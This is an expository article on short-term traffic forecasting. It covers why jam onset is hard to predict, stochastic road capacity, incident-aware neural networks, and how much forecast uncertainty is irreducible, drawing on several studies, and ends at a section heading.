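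A network that learns from five-minute averages can't detect how such a jam starts. About 150 vehicles pass in five minutes at this flow, and one car driving 1 km/h slower changes their mean speed by less than 0.01 km/h. The disturbance can then grow into a clear slowdown before the interval ends. At best, the network can learn that traffic is dense enough for a disturbance to grow.

### Why the basic flow equation cannot start a wave

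The most widely used model of traffic as a continuous flow is LWR, named after Lighthill, Whitham and Richards. It says that vehicles do not vanish and that flow q depends only on the density k at the same place and moment:

∂k/∂t + ∂q(k)/∂x = 0

This is the continuous version of the vehicle count used to derive the formula for a front's speed. LWR describes the movement of existing fronts well. It can also predict a queue forming where a lane ends and demand exceeds capacity.

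But on a uniform road, the LWR model can't turn nearly uniform traffic into stop-and-go waves. In smooth traffic, the equation moves each density value along the road without changing it. Where values collide, they form a front between densities that already existed. If density starts between 24 and 26 vehicles per kilometre everywhere, it stays in that range, as Bressan and Kanale Suresha show in *A Two-Fluxes Stochastic Model of Traffic Waves* (2026). Drivers in the model instantly adopt the right speed for the local density, so they don't have the delay that makes real drivers overreact.

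Bressan and Kanale Suresha add waves by using two flow curves. The higher curve applies in most places, but the lower one applies where density falls steeply in the driving direction, as it does where drivers accelerate out of a jam. Uniform traffic is still a solution of the new equation, but so are infinitely many other patterns in which a spike in density appears out of nothing at some place and time. A driver who meets a spike suddenly enters dense traffic, passes gradually into traffic thinner than normal, and then catches up with the ordinary flow ahead.

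Since the equation allows spikes anywhere, the model needs a rule for choosing among them. Bressan and Kanale Suresha draw the possible times from a Poisson process and the places uniformly along the road. With an average of λ possible spikes per minute, the chance of waiting longer than s minutes for the next one is

P(wait > s) = exp(−λs)

If λ is one per ten minutes, there is a 37 percent chance of no spike in the next ten minutes, whether the last one appeared a minute ago or an hour ago. The random process also provably has a single long-run distribution. Under this model, a forecaster could learn how many waves to expect in a typical hour, but could not use past traffic to predict when and where the next one will start. The model assumes this unpredictability, though, and real traffic may give more warning.

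### A capacity that nobody knows in advance

At a bottleneck, a forecaster would like to compare demand with capacity. But even at one place and under constant external conditions, a road's capacity varies, as Wu and Geistefeldt (2014) note. Brilon and Geistefeldt (2007), in *A Stochastic Approach for Freeway Performance Estimation*, therefore treat capacity as a random variable. The probability that a flow q causes a breakdown is the probability that capacity happens to be below q, and they describe it with a Weibull curve:

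F(q) = 1 − exp(−(q/β)^α)

Here β sets the general level of capacity, and α sets how steeply the risk rises with flow.

Mikolasek fitted such a curve to data from a Czech motorway, where two lanes became one ahead of roadworks. Over 19 days, a detector about 100 metres before the lane drop recorded 52 breakdowns. Counting each lorry as an equivalent number of cars, some happened at a flow of only 1,120 cars an hour, and one at 2,240. A jam can start there when just a few drivers fail to merge smoothly and come to a stop.

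The fit also corrects an error in earlier work. The older formula treated the flow at the moment of breakdown as exactly the road's capacity, but a breakdown only shows that capacity was lower than that flow. The correction reduced α from 10.4 to 6.75 on the same data, so risk rises less steeply with flow than the older method implied. The average error in the predicted number of breakdowns fell from 40 percent to 8 percent, although Mikolasek measured this on the data used for the fit.

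With the corrected values, β is 146.4 cars per three minutes. Each minute has a separate probability F of a breakdown, so if flow stays constant, the probability of a breakdown within T minutes is 1 − (1 − F)^T.

| Flow (cars per hour) | Risk per minute | Risk within 15 min | Risk within 30 min | Median time to breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0.7% | 10% | 19% | 101 min |
| 1,600 | 1.7% | 22% | 40% | 41 min |
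| 1,800 | 3.7% | 43% | 67% | 19 min |
| 2,000 | 7.3% | 68% | 90% | 9 min |

Even if a forecaster knew that 1,600 cars an hour would arrive for the next half hour, the best forecast from flow alone would be a 40 percent chance of a jam. A network trained on absolute error to output a single speed would forecast free flow at 1,600 cars an hour and a jam at 1,800, and both forecasts would often be wrong.

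Simulations show the same spread of outcomes. *Failure of classical traffic flow theories* (2016) describes repeated runs with 1,364 vehicles an hour on the main road and 400 from a ramp. The runs differed only in their random starting values, and the probability of a breakdown was 77.5 percent. On real roads, some of the apparent randomness may come from things a flow count leaves out, such as a slow lorry or a tight group of cars on the ramp.

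### Demand that the sensors have not recorded yet

Flow isn't known in advance either, and a small error in it can change the estimated risk a lot. When the risk is low, F is close to (q/β)^α, so 5 percent more traffic raises the risk per minute by about 39 percent if α is 6.75. Brilon and Geistefeldt give an α of about 13 for German motorways without speed limits, which would raise the increase to 89 percent. But they used the older formula, so 13 may be too high.

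Suppose demand at the Czech lane drop rises by 20 cars an hour every minute. If a crash on a parallel road sends another 200 cars an hour onto the motorway, the flow reaches each level ten minutes earlier than usual, and the jam is likely to begin about ten minutes earlier too. If the diverted cars join at a ramp 3 km upstream, detectors on the motorway record them only two minutes before they reach the bottleneck. A network that predicts the usual rush-hour flow from the time of day will therefore forecast the jam too late, even if it has learned perfectly how flow affects the risk.

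Short-term fluctuations add to this. If an average of 80 cars arrive independently every three minutes, the standard deviation is about 9 cars. The flow could easily be 1,420 cars an hour in one three-minute period and 1,780 in the next, without any change in the underlying demand.

An operator's actions also affect when a jam begins. When variable speed limits were active ahead of the Czech roadworks, the risk of a breakdown at a given flow was 40 to 50 percent lower. A model trained only on days without the limits would overestimate the risk on days with them.

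### Networks that predict breakdowns

A neural network can estimate the risk from far more than flow, including speeds in each lane, ramp traffic and readings from upstream detectors. Zechin and Cybis (2023) used a variational LSTM, a network that makes many forecasts from the same input, each with a different random part of the network switched off. The share of forecasts in which speed collapses can serve as a breakdown probability, which suits the problem much better than a single speed forecast. However, the spread between these forecasts depends on the network's settings as well as the traffic, so an operator would need to check whether jams follow 40 percent of the warnings that give a 40 percent probability.

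Tests of ordinary speed forecasts suggest that deep learning models have trouble predicting the onset of a jam. Simons's networks, for example, made some of their largest errors at onset. But those networks forecast speeds in general, so their errors don't show how well a current network trained specifically on breakdowns could do.

Such a network has few breakdowns to learn from. Even at the busy Czech roadworks, only 52 of the 7,447 usable records (0.7 percent) were breakdowns. A network has thousands of parameters to estimate from those 52 breakdowns, whereas the Weibull curve has only two. Pooling data from many bottlenecks would help, as long as the bottlenecks behave alike.

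Because breakdowns are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct warnings. Suppose a model checks for a breakdown in each 15-minute period for 12 hours a day, catches 80 percent of breakdowns and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other periods. At the Czech site, which had 2.7 breakdowns a day, it would give about 2.2 correct warnings and 4.5 false ones daily. At a site with one breakdown every two days, it would give about 12 false warnings for every correct one.

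A fair test would compare the network with the simple curve, which has two fitted parameters and takes the current flow as input, using only moments when traffic is still flowing freely. If the network can't beat the curve, the extra detectors have not helped it predict a jam.

### Forecasting a crash and forecasting its effects

Crashes are much harder to forecast than their effects on traffic. *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Californian data in which Alameda County had 521 sensors and 14,687 incidents in 2023, including minor ones such as debris and flat tyres. If each sensor's year is divided into five-minute intervals, that is roughly one incident for every 3,700 intervals. Even if a model could identify moments when the risk was ten times higher than normal, the chance of an incident near a particular sensor in a five-minute interval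 would be below 0.3 percent. That might justify stationing a patrol car nearby, but it is too low to forecast a jam.

Bad weather and events are different because people often know about them hours or days ahead. Brilon and Geistefeldt represent bad weather by lowering β. If rain reduced β by 10 percent at the Czech lane drop, the risk of a breakdown within half an hour at 1,600 cars an hour would rise from 40 to 64 percent. A network could take a rain forecast as input, provided its training data contain enough wet days. It could also take a calendar of matches and concerts. Polson and Sokolov's network received only sensor readings, although the football game and the snowy day they studied were public knowledge before traffic slowed.

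Researchers now test whether giving networks crash reports improves their forecasts. Fan and colleagues' network receives the last hour of traffic and any incident in the current five-minute interval, and forecasts flow for the next hour. For each sensor, it weighs the incidents by their type and location, including whether they lie upstream or downstream. It then adds to the forecast an incident effect that fades over time.

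Averaged over the hour, the network's mean absolute error in Alameda County was 12.69, which is 5.7 percent lower than the best competing network's 13.45. In Contra Costa and Orange counties, the error was about 5 percent lower. Part of the gain comes from having incident data. When Fan and colleagues gave the competing network the same data, its error after accidents in Alameda was 13.52, and their own network's was only 2 percent lower, at 13.22.

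They also sorted the Alameda errors by type of incident. The error was 8.50 for bad weather, 12.40 for broken-down vehicles and 15.11 for police activity. Errors in flow tend to be smaller when there is less traffic, so the low figure for weather does not mean its effects are easy to forecast.

The fading effect is surprisingly short, given that a serious crash can hold up traffic for hours. Its weight after τ five-minute steps is exp(−τ²/2), which is 61 percent after 5 minutes, 14 percent after 10 and 1 percent after 15. Any later effect has to come from the other parts of the neural network, which also receive the incident data.

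### Accident reports in Tokyo and California

Wang, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Resilient Transportation*, tested more directly what accident reports add to a forecast. Their network, ConFormer, is a transformer, which is built around attention. It spreads information about accidents and lane closures to neighbouring roads, then uses it to rescale its internal numbers, so that the same traffic readings can lead to a different forecast after an accident. They trained it with and without accident data on 1,843 stretches of Tokyo expressway and on two Californian road networks. The table gives mean absolute errors for speed in Tokyo and flow in California.

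| Area | Normal traffic | Accidents, with accident data | Accidents, without accident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 6.37 | 8.98 | 10.97 |
| San Diego | 16.75 | 22.36 | 23.27 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 19.82 | 26.95 | 28.17 |

In Tokyo, accident data reduced the error after accidents by 18 percent but hardly changed the error in normal traffic, which was 6.39 without the data. An average over the whole test would have hidden almost the entire benefit. In California, the reduction was only about 4 percent. The Tokyo records come from the national road traffic information centre and the Californian ones from a database that draws on online map services, so better records in Tokyo could explain the difference. But the models also forecast different quantities at different intervals in the two tests, so it is hard to tell whether the records are the cause.

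Crash reports clearly help, but even with them, errors after accidents were 33 to 41 percent higher than in normal traffic.

### Crashes in places the network has never seen

Crashes can happen anywhere, so a useful model must work where it has no past crashes to learn from. Saroj, Myers and Niu (2026), in *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction*, tested this in a simulation of city streets in Nashville. Their model receives only an indicator that an incident is under way somewhere and vehicle counts from 129 junctions with traffic lights. It uses 15 minutes of data to forecast travel times on twelve routes for trips that start 5 to 15 minutes later.

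They trained it on 80 simulated mornings without incidents and 360 with a blocked lane, at 12 locations. The total error, as a share of total travel time, was as follows:

| Test | Error |
|---|---|
| All test cases | 9.67% |
| During incidents at the training locations | 6.45% |
| At 30 new locations | 13.62% |

The percentage error is smallest during incidents only because trips take longer then, so the same error in seconds is a smaller share of the travel time. On the routes that the blockages affected, forecasts were off by 2.0 minutes on average, which is quite good given that simulated travel times varied by 1.3 minutes between runs under identical conditions.

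The error was between 7 and 9 percent at most of the new locations, but it was much higher at a few and reached 64 percent at one. Saroj and colleagues suggest that the incident signal may cause these larger errors because it does not identify the blocked street. An operator would have no obvious way to know in advance which locations will have large errors.

The gap between familiar and new locations may be partly due to how Saroj and colleagues split their data. They assigned overlapping 15-minute windows to training and testing at random, so many test windows had near-copies in the training data. They acknowledge that this makes the results at the training locations too optimistic. Every blockage also began at 8:15, and real detectors are less reliable than simulated ones.

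### What a late report costs

None of these tests shows what happens when a report arrives late. Fan and colleagues place each incident in the interval in which it occurred, and Saroj and colleagues assume that someone has already detected the incident.

Suppose a crash blocks a lane at 8:00, but the report reaches the control room at 8:08 and enters the forecast at 8:10. A forecast for 8:15 that includes the crash then comes 5 minutes ahead instead of 15. By then, drivers who were 30 km away at 8:00 are only 15 km away, and some may have passed the last exit. The delay uses up two thirds of the first 15 minutes after the crash, when a warning can still keep many drivers out of the queue.

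By 8:10 the detectors may have revealed the jam anyway. If the queue grows at 15 km/h, it is 2.5 km long by then and has reached about three detectors spaced 0.8 km apart. The report is still useful for what detectors can't measure, such as how many lanes are closed and when they might reopen.

Late reports are a particular problem for Fan and colleagues' design, which uses only incidents from the current interval, on the assumption that the traffic data already reflect older ones. A crash reported after ten minutes would count as old before the network received it. The operator could enter it as new, but the network never trained on new incidents with queues already several kilometres long. Researchers could easily measure how much late reports worsen the forecasts by moving every incident record 5, 10 or 15 minutes later and repeating the test.

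## How much of the error can no model remove?

Better incident reports and better neural networks can remove part of a forecast's error. The rest comes from things that none of the inputs record, such as a driver about to brake too hard or drivers who have not left home yet. An operator choosing between a better model, more data and a new kind of sensor needs to know how large each part is.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data or an inadequate model. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with unlimited data of the same types.

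### How an ensemble splits the uncertainty

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. For each place and time, network i outputs a distribution of speeds with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². If the training data contain many similar moments, the networks should all arrive at nearly the same distribution, and its width is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. If the moment is unusual, the data do not pin the networks down and their forecasts scatter. That scatter is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty:

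total variance = average of σᵢ² + variance of μᵢ

For example, three networks might forecast the speed on one link in half an hour:

| Network | Mean (km/h) | Standard deviation (km/h) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 | 144 |
| B | 64 | 10 | 100 |
| C | 68 | 14 | 196 |

The average variance is 146.7 and the variance of the three means is 10.7, so the total is 157.3. The corresponding standard deviations are 12.1 km/h aleatoric, 3.3 km/h epistemic and 12.5 km/h in total. Because the parts add as squares, removing all the epistemic error would lower the expected error only from 12.5 to 12.1 km/h. If the means were 30, 60 and 90 km/h instead, the epistemic part would be 24.5 km/h, and more data or a better model could reduce the error a great deal.

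A second version of the split uses entropy, H = −∫ p(v) ln p(v) dv, which is larger for a more spread-out distribution. The entropy of the networks' average distribution equals the average entropy of the individual distributions plus their average divergence from the average distribution. The divergence also includes differences in the shape of the distributions. If two networks both forecast a mean of 60 km/h, one with a narrow distribution and one with a wide one, the variance between their means is zero but the divergence is positive.

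### 193 links around Amsterdam

Li and colleagues at Delft University of Technology applied both versions to nine motorways around Amsterdam in their 2024 study, *How predictable are macroscopic traffic states*. They divided the roads into 193 links of 400 metres and averaged speed and flow over 4-minute intervals. Their neural networks used the last 60 minutes of data to forecast speeds for the next 40 minutes.

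They trained on data from 2018 and tested on March to May of 2019 and of 2022, before and after the Dutch lockdowns. They kept only moments when the speed on some link fell below 40 km/h within the 20 minutes before or after. This left 12,964 moments for training, 4,053 for the 2019 test and 3,163 for the 2022 test. The selection makes the average errors larger than in tests full of free-flowing traffic.

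The ensemble had up to 15 networks. Each is a version of ASTGCN that replaces attention between places with the dynamic graph convolution from the team's earlier Rotterdam network. Each outputs a Beta distribution, here a single-peaked curve between zero and the speed limit.

| Forecaster | MAE 2019 (km/h) | RMSE 2019 (km/h) | MAE 2022 (km/h) | RMSE 2022 (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 network | 5.95 | 11.77 | 5.22 | 10.80 |
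| 5 networks | 5.83 | 11.55 | 5.02 | 10.34 |
| 10 networks | 5.77 | 11.46 | 4.96 | 10.25 |
| 15 networks | 5.76 | 11.46 | 4.96 | 10.24 |
| Original ASTGCN | 5.89 | 11.31 | 4.99 | 10.92 |

Both kinds of uncertainty grew with the prediction horizon, but the aleatoric part was much larger at every horizon and in both years. The errors in the table can be used to check this roughly. For any ensemble, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their averaged forecast plus the variance of their mean forecasts. If the single network in the table is typical of the others, the members' disagreement, measured as the square root of that variance, was about √(11.77² − 11.46²) = 2.7 km/h in 2019 and 3.4 km/h in 2022. Both are small compared with the total errors of more than 10 km/h.

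Epistemic uncertainty measured by entropy was clearly higher after the lockdowns, when traffic was less familiar to networks trained on 2018 data. Measured by variance, it was almost the same as in 2018. Li and colleagues therefore recommend variance for judging how far errors could still fall and entropy for finding unusual traffic. Only 11 test samples stood out as completely unlike the training data, and large-scale detector failure caused them.

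### Forecasts with two peaks

Aleatoric uncertainty was lowest when the networks forecast free flow, somewhat higher when they forecast heavy congestion, and highest when they forecast speeds of 50 to 60 km/h. To find out why, Li and colleagues trained another network that assigns a probability to each 1 km/h step of speed, so the forecast distribution can take any shape. In the example they show, the forecast for the next few minutes had one narrow peak. Further ahead, it had two peaks, one at a congested speed and one at a free-flowing speed.

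A one-peaked curve fitted to such a forecast has its mean in the gap between the peaks, which explains why the uncertainty is highest in the middle. If the only possible speeds are 20 and 90 km/h and the mean forecast is m, the standard deviation is

√((90 − m) × (m − 20))

This is zero when m is 20 or 90, 24 km/h when m is 80, and at its maximum of 35 km/h when m is 55.

Li and colleagues explain the two peaks with traffic theory. Upstream of a major bottleneck, most four-minute averages show either free flow or heavy congestion. Speeds in between are rare and mostly occur while a front or a stop-and-go wave is passing. Averages of speed and flow don't show the sudden braking or lane change that sets off such a wave. The capacity drop is a second reason. Once flow has fallen to the lower value, the fundamental diagram allows that flow at two densities, one free and one congested, and which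 one occurs depends on how drivers behave.

Speed distributions on other roads also have two peaks. *Shape-Constrained Univariate Density Estimation* (2018) reports peaks near 36 and 59 mph in California at a flow of 1,400 vehicles per lane per hour, though its method required the curve to have two peaks. *Anomaly detection and classification in traffic flow data* (2020) shows peaks near 60 and 100 km/h in a 15-minute window on another road. But these distributions only describe speeds at a given flow or in a given window. They do not prove that a forecast must have two peaks, because the latest detector reading usually shows which of the two states a road is in now. The Amsterdam result is much more direct evidence that forecasts need two peaks.

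Li and colleagues conclude that forecasts will not improve substantially with more speed and flow data, even from rare situations, or with more sophisticated models. They expect larger gains from new types of data, such as vehicle trajectories.

### A limit estimated without a forecasting model

Two earlier studies by the same team support this conclusion in different ways. Li, Knoop and van Lint (2022), in *Estimate the limit of predictability in short-term traffic forecasting*, tried to calculate the smallest possible error directly from the data. If Y is the future speed, X is the input and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains in Y once X is known, any forecast obeys

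mean squared error ≥ exp(2 × H(Y|X)) / (2πe)

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the right-hand side is exactly σ².

The data covered 233 workdays in 2018 on the Rotterdam ring road, divided into 35 links. For each link and time of day, Li and colleagues pooled readings from all days taken within 20 minutes of that time. They kept only readings from places close enough for a wave to arrive in time, then estimated the entropy from how tightly similar cases cluster. Downstream readings lowered the limit considerably, while upstream readings hardly changed it.

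The limit rises quickly with the horizon. For the total number of vehicles on the ring at about 5:30 p.m., the smallest possible RMSE was 60 vehicles at 5 minutes ahead and up to 160 at 20 minutes. Speed was hardest to forecast at three places:

- a busy on-ramp in the north, where nobody knows how many vehicles are about to join;
- the exit of an underwater tunnel in the west;
- an off-ramp in the southeast where stop-and-go waves tend to end.

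The ring has 38 ramps and motorway connections, but Li and colleagues suggest extra sensors only around these three places.

The errors of the tested models, including DCRNN and STGCN, came close to the lower limit but stayed above it almost everywhere. On the link with the lowest average speed, STGCN's error was about 2 km/h above the limit even in free-flowing evening traffic.

This gap can greatly exaggerate the room for improvement, because the estimated limit is too low when the distribution of speeds has two peaks. If the peaks are equally likely, at 20 and 90 km/h, and each has a standard deviation of 5 km/h, the formula gives a minimum RMSE of 10 km/h, but the best single forecast, 55 km/h, has an RMSE of 35 km/h. The estimate could also be too high, because with only 233 days of data, the most similar cases may not be very similar, which would make traffic look less predictable than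 it is.

### How much detector data is useful

Li, Knoop and van Lint (2023), in *Distil the Informative Essence of Loop Detector Data Set*, studied how much of the data a network needs. They again used data from the Amsterdam motorways, this time two-minute readings from peak periods, and forecast 30 minutes ahead. Instead of an ensemble they used evidential learning, in which a single network outputs a distribution and a measure of how much evidence supports it. Aleatoric uncertainty was 6.01 km/h and epistemic uncertainty was 2.35 km/h. Their squares add, so the total was 6.45 km/h. Removing all the epistemic uncertainty would therefore reduce the error by about 7 percent.

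They then ranked the moments from 2018 and 2019 by epistemic uncertainty. Discarding the lowest 70 percent barely changed the error of a newly trained network, even when errors at speeds below 60 km/h counted four times. From 2020 and 2021 they kept only the moments above the same threshold, about 15 percent. Tests on 2022 gave these results:

| Training data | Moments | MAE (km/h) | RMSE (km/h) |
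|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2018–2019 | 34,215 | 3.01 | 6.99 |
| The same, plus the ordinary moments of 2020–2021 | 70,345 | 3.01 | 6.82 |
| Only the unusual moments of 2018–2021 | 15,568 | 2.90 | 6.70 |

The smallest training set, about a fifth of the four years' data, gave the best forecasts. But the comparison didn't include a network trained on all the data, so it doesn't show whether adding the discarded moments to the unusual ones would have improved the forecasts. It does show that more data of the same type can help a little. The smallest set included roughly 5,300 new moments from 2020 and 2021, and with them the RMSE fell by 4 percent, even though the set left out most of the older data. Storing records of rare congestion is therefore still useful.

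*Uncertainty Quantification and Predictability Analysis for Traffic Forecasting at Multiple Scales* (Li, 2023), the doctoral thesis that brings this work together, advises practitioners to "stop investing in developing more complex forecasting models" if those models use only average speed, density or flow and aim only at accuracy.

### Irreducible with which inputs?

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, though machine-learning researchers often call it irreducible without that qualification. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional variables can reduce it in practice. *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) likewise describes the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as "not absolute", since complete knowledge might make all aleatoric uncertainty epistemic.

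Suppose that on certain mornings the detector data imply a 40 percent chance of a jam, and that traffic moves at 20 km/h in a jam and 90 km/h otherwise. The standard deviation of the speed is then 34 km/h, and no model with the same inputs can have a lower root-mean-square error on those mornings. Adding a camera that measures the gaps between vehicles might split these mornings into some with a 90 percent chance of a jam and others with a 10 percent chance. The standard deviation would then fall to 21 km/h in both groups, even though the traffic is the same.

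The Delft team agrees and therefore recommends new types of data. *MMCAformer* (2026) provides some support, as its prediction intervals in congestion narrowed when the network also received data on hard braking and acceleration. The other half of the argument is also sound. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) defines the limit by the information available when the forecast is made, and shows that a more complex model can't help where this limit accounts for most of the error.

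But the Amsterdam networks were not given the time of day, although it is always known. Li and colleagues deliberately left out daily and weekly patterns because these do not cause traffic and might lead to overfitting. That is reasonable for a model meant to represent how traffic moves, but less suitable for estimating the minimum error, because any information about future demand can lower that minimum, whether or not it is a cause. In tests by Martin and colleagues, adding the time of day reduced a linear model's error on one Californian dataset by a fifth. A graph network would probably gain less, but some of the uncertainty that the Amsterdam study counts as aleatoric may disappear with that input. The Rotterdam estimate avoids this problem by treating each time of day separately.

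### Networks that share a mistake

An ensemble measures only the disagreement among its networks, so it can't detect an error they all make. For example, if traffic on a link is truly unpredictable by 6 km/h and every network also misplaces the waves in the same way, adding an error of 8 km/h, each network learns to widen its distribution to √(6² + 8²) = 10 km/h. Because their predictions agree, the ensemble counts all 10 km/h as aleatoric uncertainty, although a better design could remove the 8 km/h error. This could easily happen with traffic. The team's own Rotterdam network misplaced waves when its reach was too short, and 15 copies with that reach would all have misplaced them.

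*Position* (2025), a paper on why estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, shows the effect on artificial data. In a region with almost no noise, the training method kept the networks from learning the true curve. The ensemble estimated high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty there, as in Amsterdam.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a more general result. In the proof's main example, a hidden coin determines what happens in situation B but has no influence on situation A, and all the training data come from A. The best forecast for B is 50:50, however much data from A the networks receive. Well-trained networks all give that forecast, so they agree perfectly, even though a few observations from B would reveal most of what there is to learn. In a test with eight small networks, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.231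 to 0.00035 during training, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

Young separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can remove from the kind that only data from a different source can remove. For example, a traffic forecasting network trained only on days without variable speed limits can't learn their effect from another thousand such days, but it could learn a lot from a few days with the limits switched on.

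Young also criticises evidential learning because its formula assumes that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. In the 2023 Amsterdam study, the epistemic figure of 2.35 km/h depends partly on a training setting that the researchers chose. The total uncertainty of 6.45 km/h was close to the measured RMSE of 6.72, which supports the total but not its split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes abandoning the two terms, arguing that researchers have given them too many meanings.

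Disagreement is still informative. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that ensembles capture only the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, but that this appears to be the larger part. Li and colleagues also ran three checks of their own:

- They replaced the true speeds with random noise that had a standard deviation of 10 km/h. The ensemble correctly estimated 9.92 km/h of aleatoric and 0.07 km/h of epistemic uncertainty.
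- They trained only on the 2,600 or so most unusual moments. Epistemic uncertainty rose almost to the level of aleatoric uncertainty, as it should with so little data.
- They shuffled the order of the input times and swapped the places to be forecast. The networks then failed to forecast any clear congestion patterns.

Li and colleagues welcome the third result because it means that their design does not learn physically impossible relations. But the result also confirms the objection. Shuffling destroys no information, so a network able to undo it could have forecast these speeds as well as before. The ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was nevertheless high at all horizons. The method therefore treated an error that came entirely from the design of the networks as irreducible. The test is extreme, and errors in the real forecasts are surely not all of this kind, but it shows that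 the method can't distinguish errors caused by network design from errors that no model could remove.

Agreement between different designs is better evidence that no model can remove some of the error. The original ASTGCN linked places differently and used a different loss, but its errors were almost the same as the ensemble's. In the 2023 study, Li and colleagues note that five years of new models after DCRNN had lowered the mean absolute error on METR-LA by only 0.32 mph. If errors mostly came from poor design, some of those models should have done much better. However, such a small average improvement could still hide a large gain at the onset of congestion.

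### One-peaked curves on one country's roads

The Beta distribution poorly fits the forecasts that matter most here, those where speed could be either low or high. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, a one-peaked Beta curve can't have a standard deviation above 29 km/h, but an even chance of 20 or 90 km/h has a standard deviation of 35 km/h. The poor fit can therefore make aleatoric uncertainty look too small as well as too large, so it makes the estimated amounts less reliable but doesn't overturn the finding that aleatoric uncertainty dominates. The network that could show two peaks was too complex to train 15 times, so there is no estimate of its epistemic uncertainty.

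All three studies also come from busy Dutch motorways and use data processed with the adaptive smoothing method. That method can leak later readings into the inputs and removes some of the slowest traffic, so the limits apply to the smoothed record and may differ for the traffic itself. Li and colleagues state that their split depends on the model's design, the inputs and how they posed the problem, and that their conclusion needs evidence from other types and sizes of road network. The split could be very different on a rural motorway with few ramps, or on a city street where traffic lights cause most of the stops.

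## Do vehicle-level data, congestion-weighted training or traffic physics help?

The Delft team expected new types of data, such as vehicle trajectories, to improve forecasts more than better networks trained on the same averages. Researchers have since tested forecasts that use data on individual drivers' braking on real motorways. Others have changed which errors count most in training, or built into the network the rule that vehicles do not vanish. Each approach reduces errors in some tests, but the gains are mostly modest, and no test shows a model forecasting a jam before something has disturbed the traffic.

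### Braking data from one vehicle in 25

*MMCAformer* uses data from connected vehicles, which report their position and speed through on-board units or drivers' phones, here every three seconds. The data cover four Florida freeways totalling 226.5 miles, where 4 to 5 percent of vehicles report. For each stretch of road and each five-minute interval, the network receives the average speed, the number of reporting vehicles and seven measures of driving behaviour: how much individual speeds vary, and how often drivers brake or accelerate lightly, moderately or hard. Braking counts as hard if a vehicle slows by about 13 km/h or more within three seconds.

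These measures can separate situations that look the same in an average. When traffic averages 80 km/h, it may be flowing steadily, or drivers may be braking and catching up again. The network combines the two kinds of data through cross-attention, which uses the traffic averages for one stretch of road to decide how much weight to give the braking data from each of the other stretches.

The table compares the network's RMSE, in mph, with and without the driving-behaviour data, for forecasts up to an hour ahead.

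| Freeway | All traffic, without | All traffic, with | Below 20 mph, without | Below 20 mph, with | Above 60 mph, without | Above 60 mph, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-4, Hillsborough | 8.23 | 7.49 | 21.74 | 19.88 | 5.20 | 4.48 |
| I-75 | 6.64 | 5.78 | 25.24 | 20.78 | 4.76 | 4.07 |
| I-275 | 7.80 | 6.71 | 15.21 | 14.14 | 5.68 | 4.82 |
| I-4, Orange and Seminole | 6.52 | 5.86 | 21.10 | 18.07 | 4.11 | 3.64 |

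The overall error fell by 9.0 to 14.0 percent, depending on the freeway. It fell by more in very slow traffic (1.1 to 4.5 mph) than in free flow (0.5 to 0.9 mph), but on two of the four freeways the percentage improvement was larger in free flow. On I-75, forecasts for traffic between 40 and 60 mph got worse. With the new data, the error for traffic below 20 mph was still 14 to 21 mph, so the forecasts often showed moving traffic where vehicles were crawling.

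Much of the gain depends on how the network uses the data. Averaged over the four freeways, the RMSE was 7.30 mph without driving-behaviour data and 6.46 mph with it. When the researchers appended the new data to the averages instead of using cross-attention, the RMSE was 7.14 mph, only 2 percent lower than without the data. Without braking data, the cross-attention layers have nothing to process, so some of the gain may come from the extra layers rather than the data.

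### How long the gain lasts

*MMCAformer* reports the width of its 90 percent prediction intervals by prediction horizon, but not its speed errors. The intervals were 10.1 to 24.0 percent narrower on average with the driving-behaviour data. On I-4 in Hillsborough County, the width fell from 14.8 to 13.2 mph for forecasts five minutes ahead and from 27.1 to 17.0 mph for forecasts an hour ahead.

Part of this narrowing corrected intervals that had been wider than necessary. Without the new data, the intervals on that freeway contained 93.2 percent of the observed speeds, more than the intended 90 percent. With the data, they contained 89.7 percent. If errors followed a normal distribution, this change in coverage alone would account for a narrowing of about 11 percent, almost half of the 24 percent reduction there.

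The intervals narrow most at the longest horizon, which is surprising because a burst of braking can hardly determine what traffic does an hour later. Frequent braking may instead show how severe the current congestion is, and so how long it is likely to last. On the one stretch of road that the paper shows in detail, braking and acceleration counts peaked when traffic was already congested. The data may therefore help forecast existing jams much better than the start of new ones, which the study does not score separately.

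### How many vehicles have to report

To test the network with fewer connected vehicles, the researchers randomly removed trips from the data. On I-4 in Hillsborough County, the mean absolute error rose from 4.46 mph when about 4 percent of vehicles reported to 4.62 mph when 1 percent did. The network without driving-behaviour data had an error of 4.79 mph with the full 4 percent, so 1 percent preserved about half of the gain from adding that data. Across all four freeways, removing trips raised the error by 3 to 8 percent.

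Detecting a new disturbance early requires more vehicles to report. If a slowdown passes back from driver to driver and a share s of them report, it reaches a reporting vehicle after 1/s vehicles on average, which is 25 vehicles at 4 percent and 100 at 1 percent. In a lane carrying 1,800 vehicles an hour, 25 vehicles pass in 50 seconds and 100 in 200 seconds. A slowdown of 1 km/h that grows by 5 percent per vehicle is still a mild 3.4 km/h at the 25th vehicle, but it would stop traffic long before the 100th.

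A 4 percent share could therefore reveal some jams while they are still forming, but only if the forecast uses the reports immediately. This network counts braking events over five minutes, which loses most of the advance warning.

### Tracking every vehicle for 20 seconds

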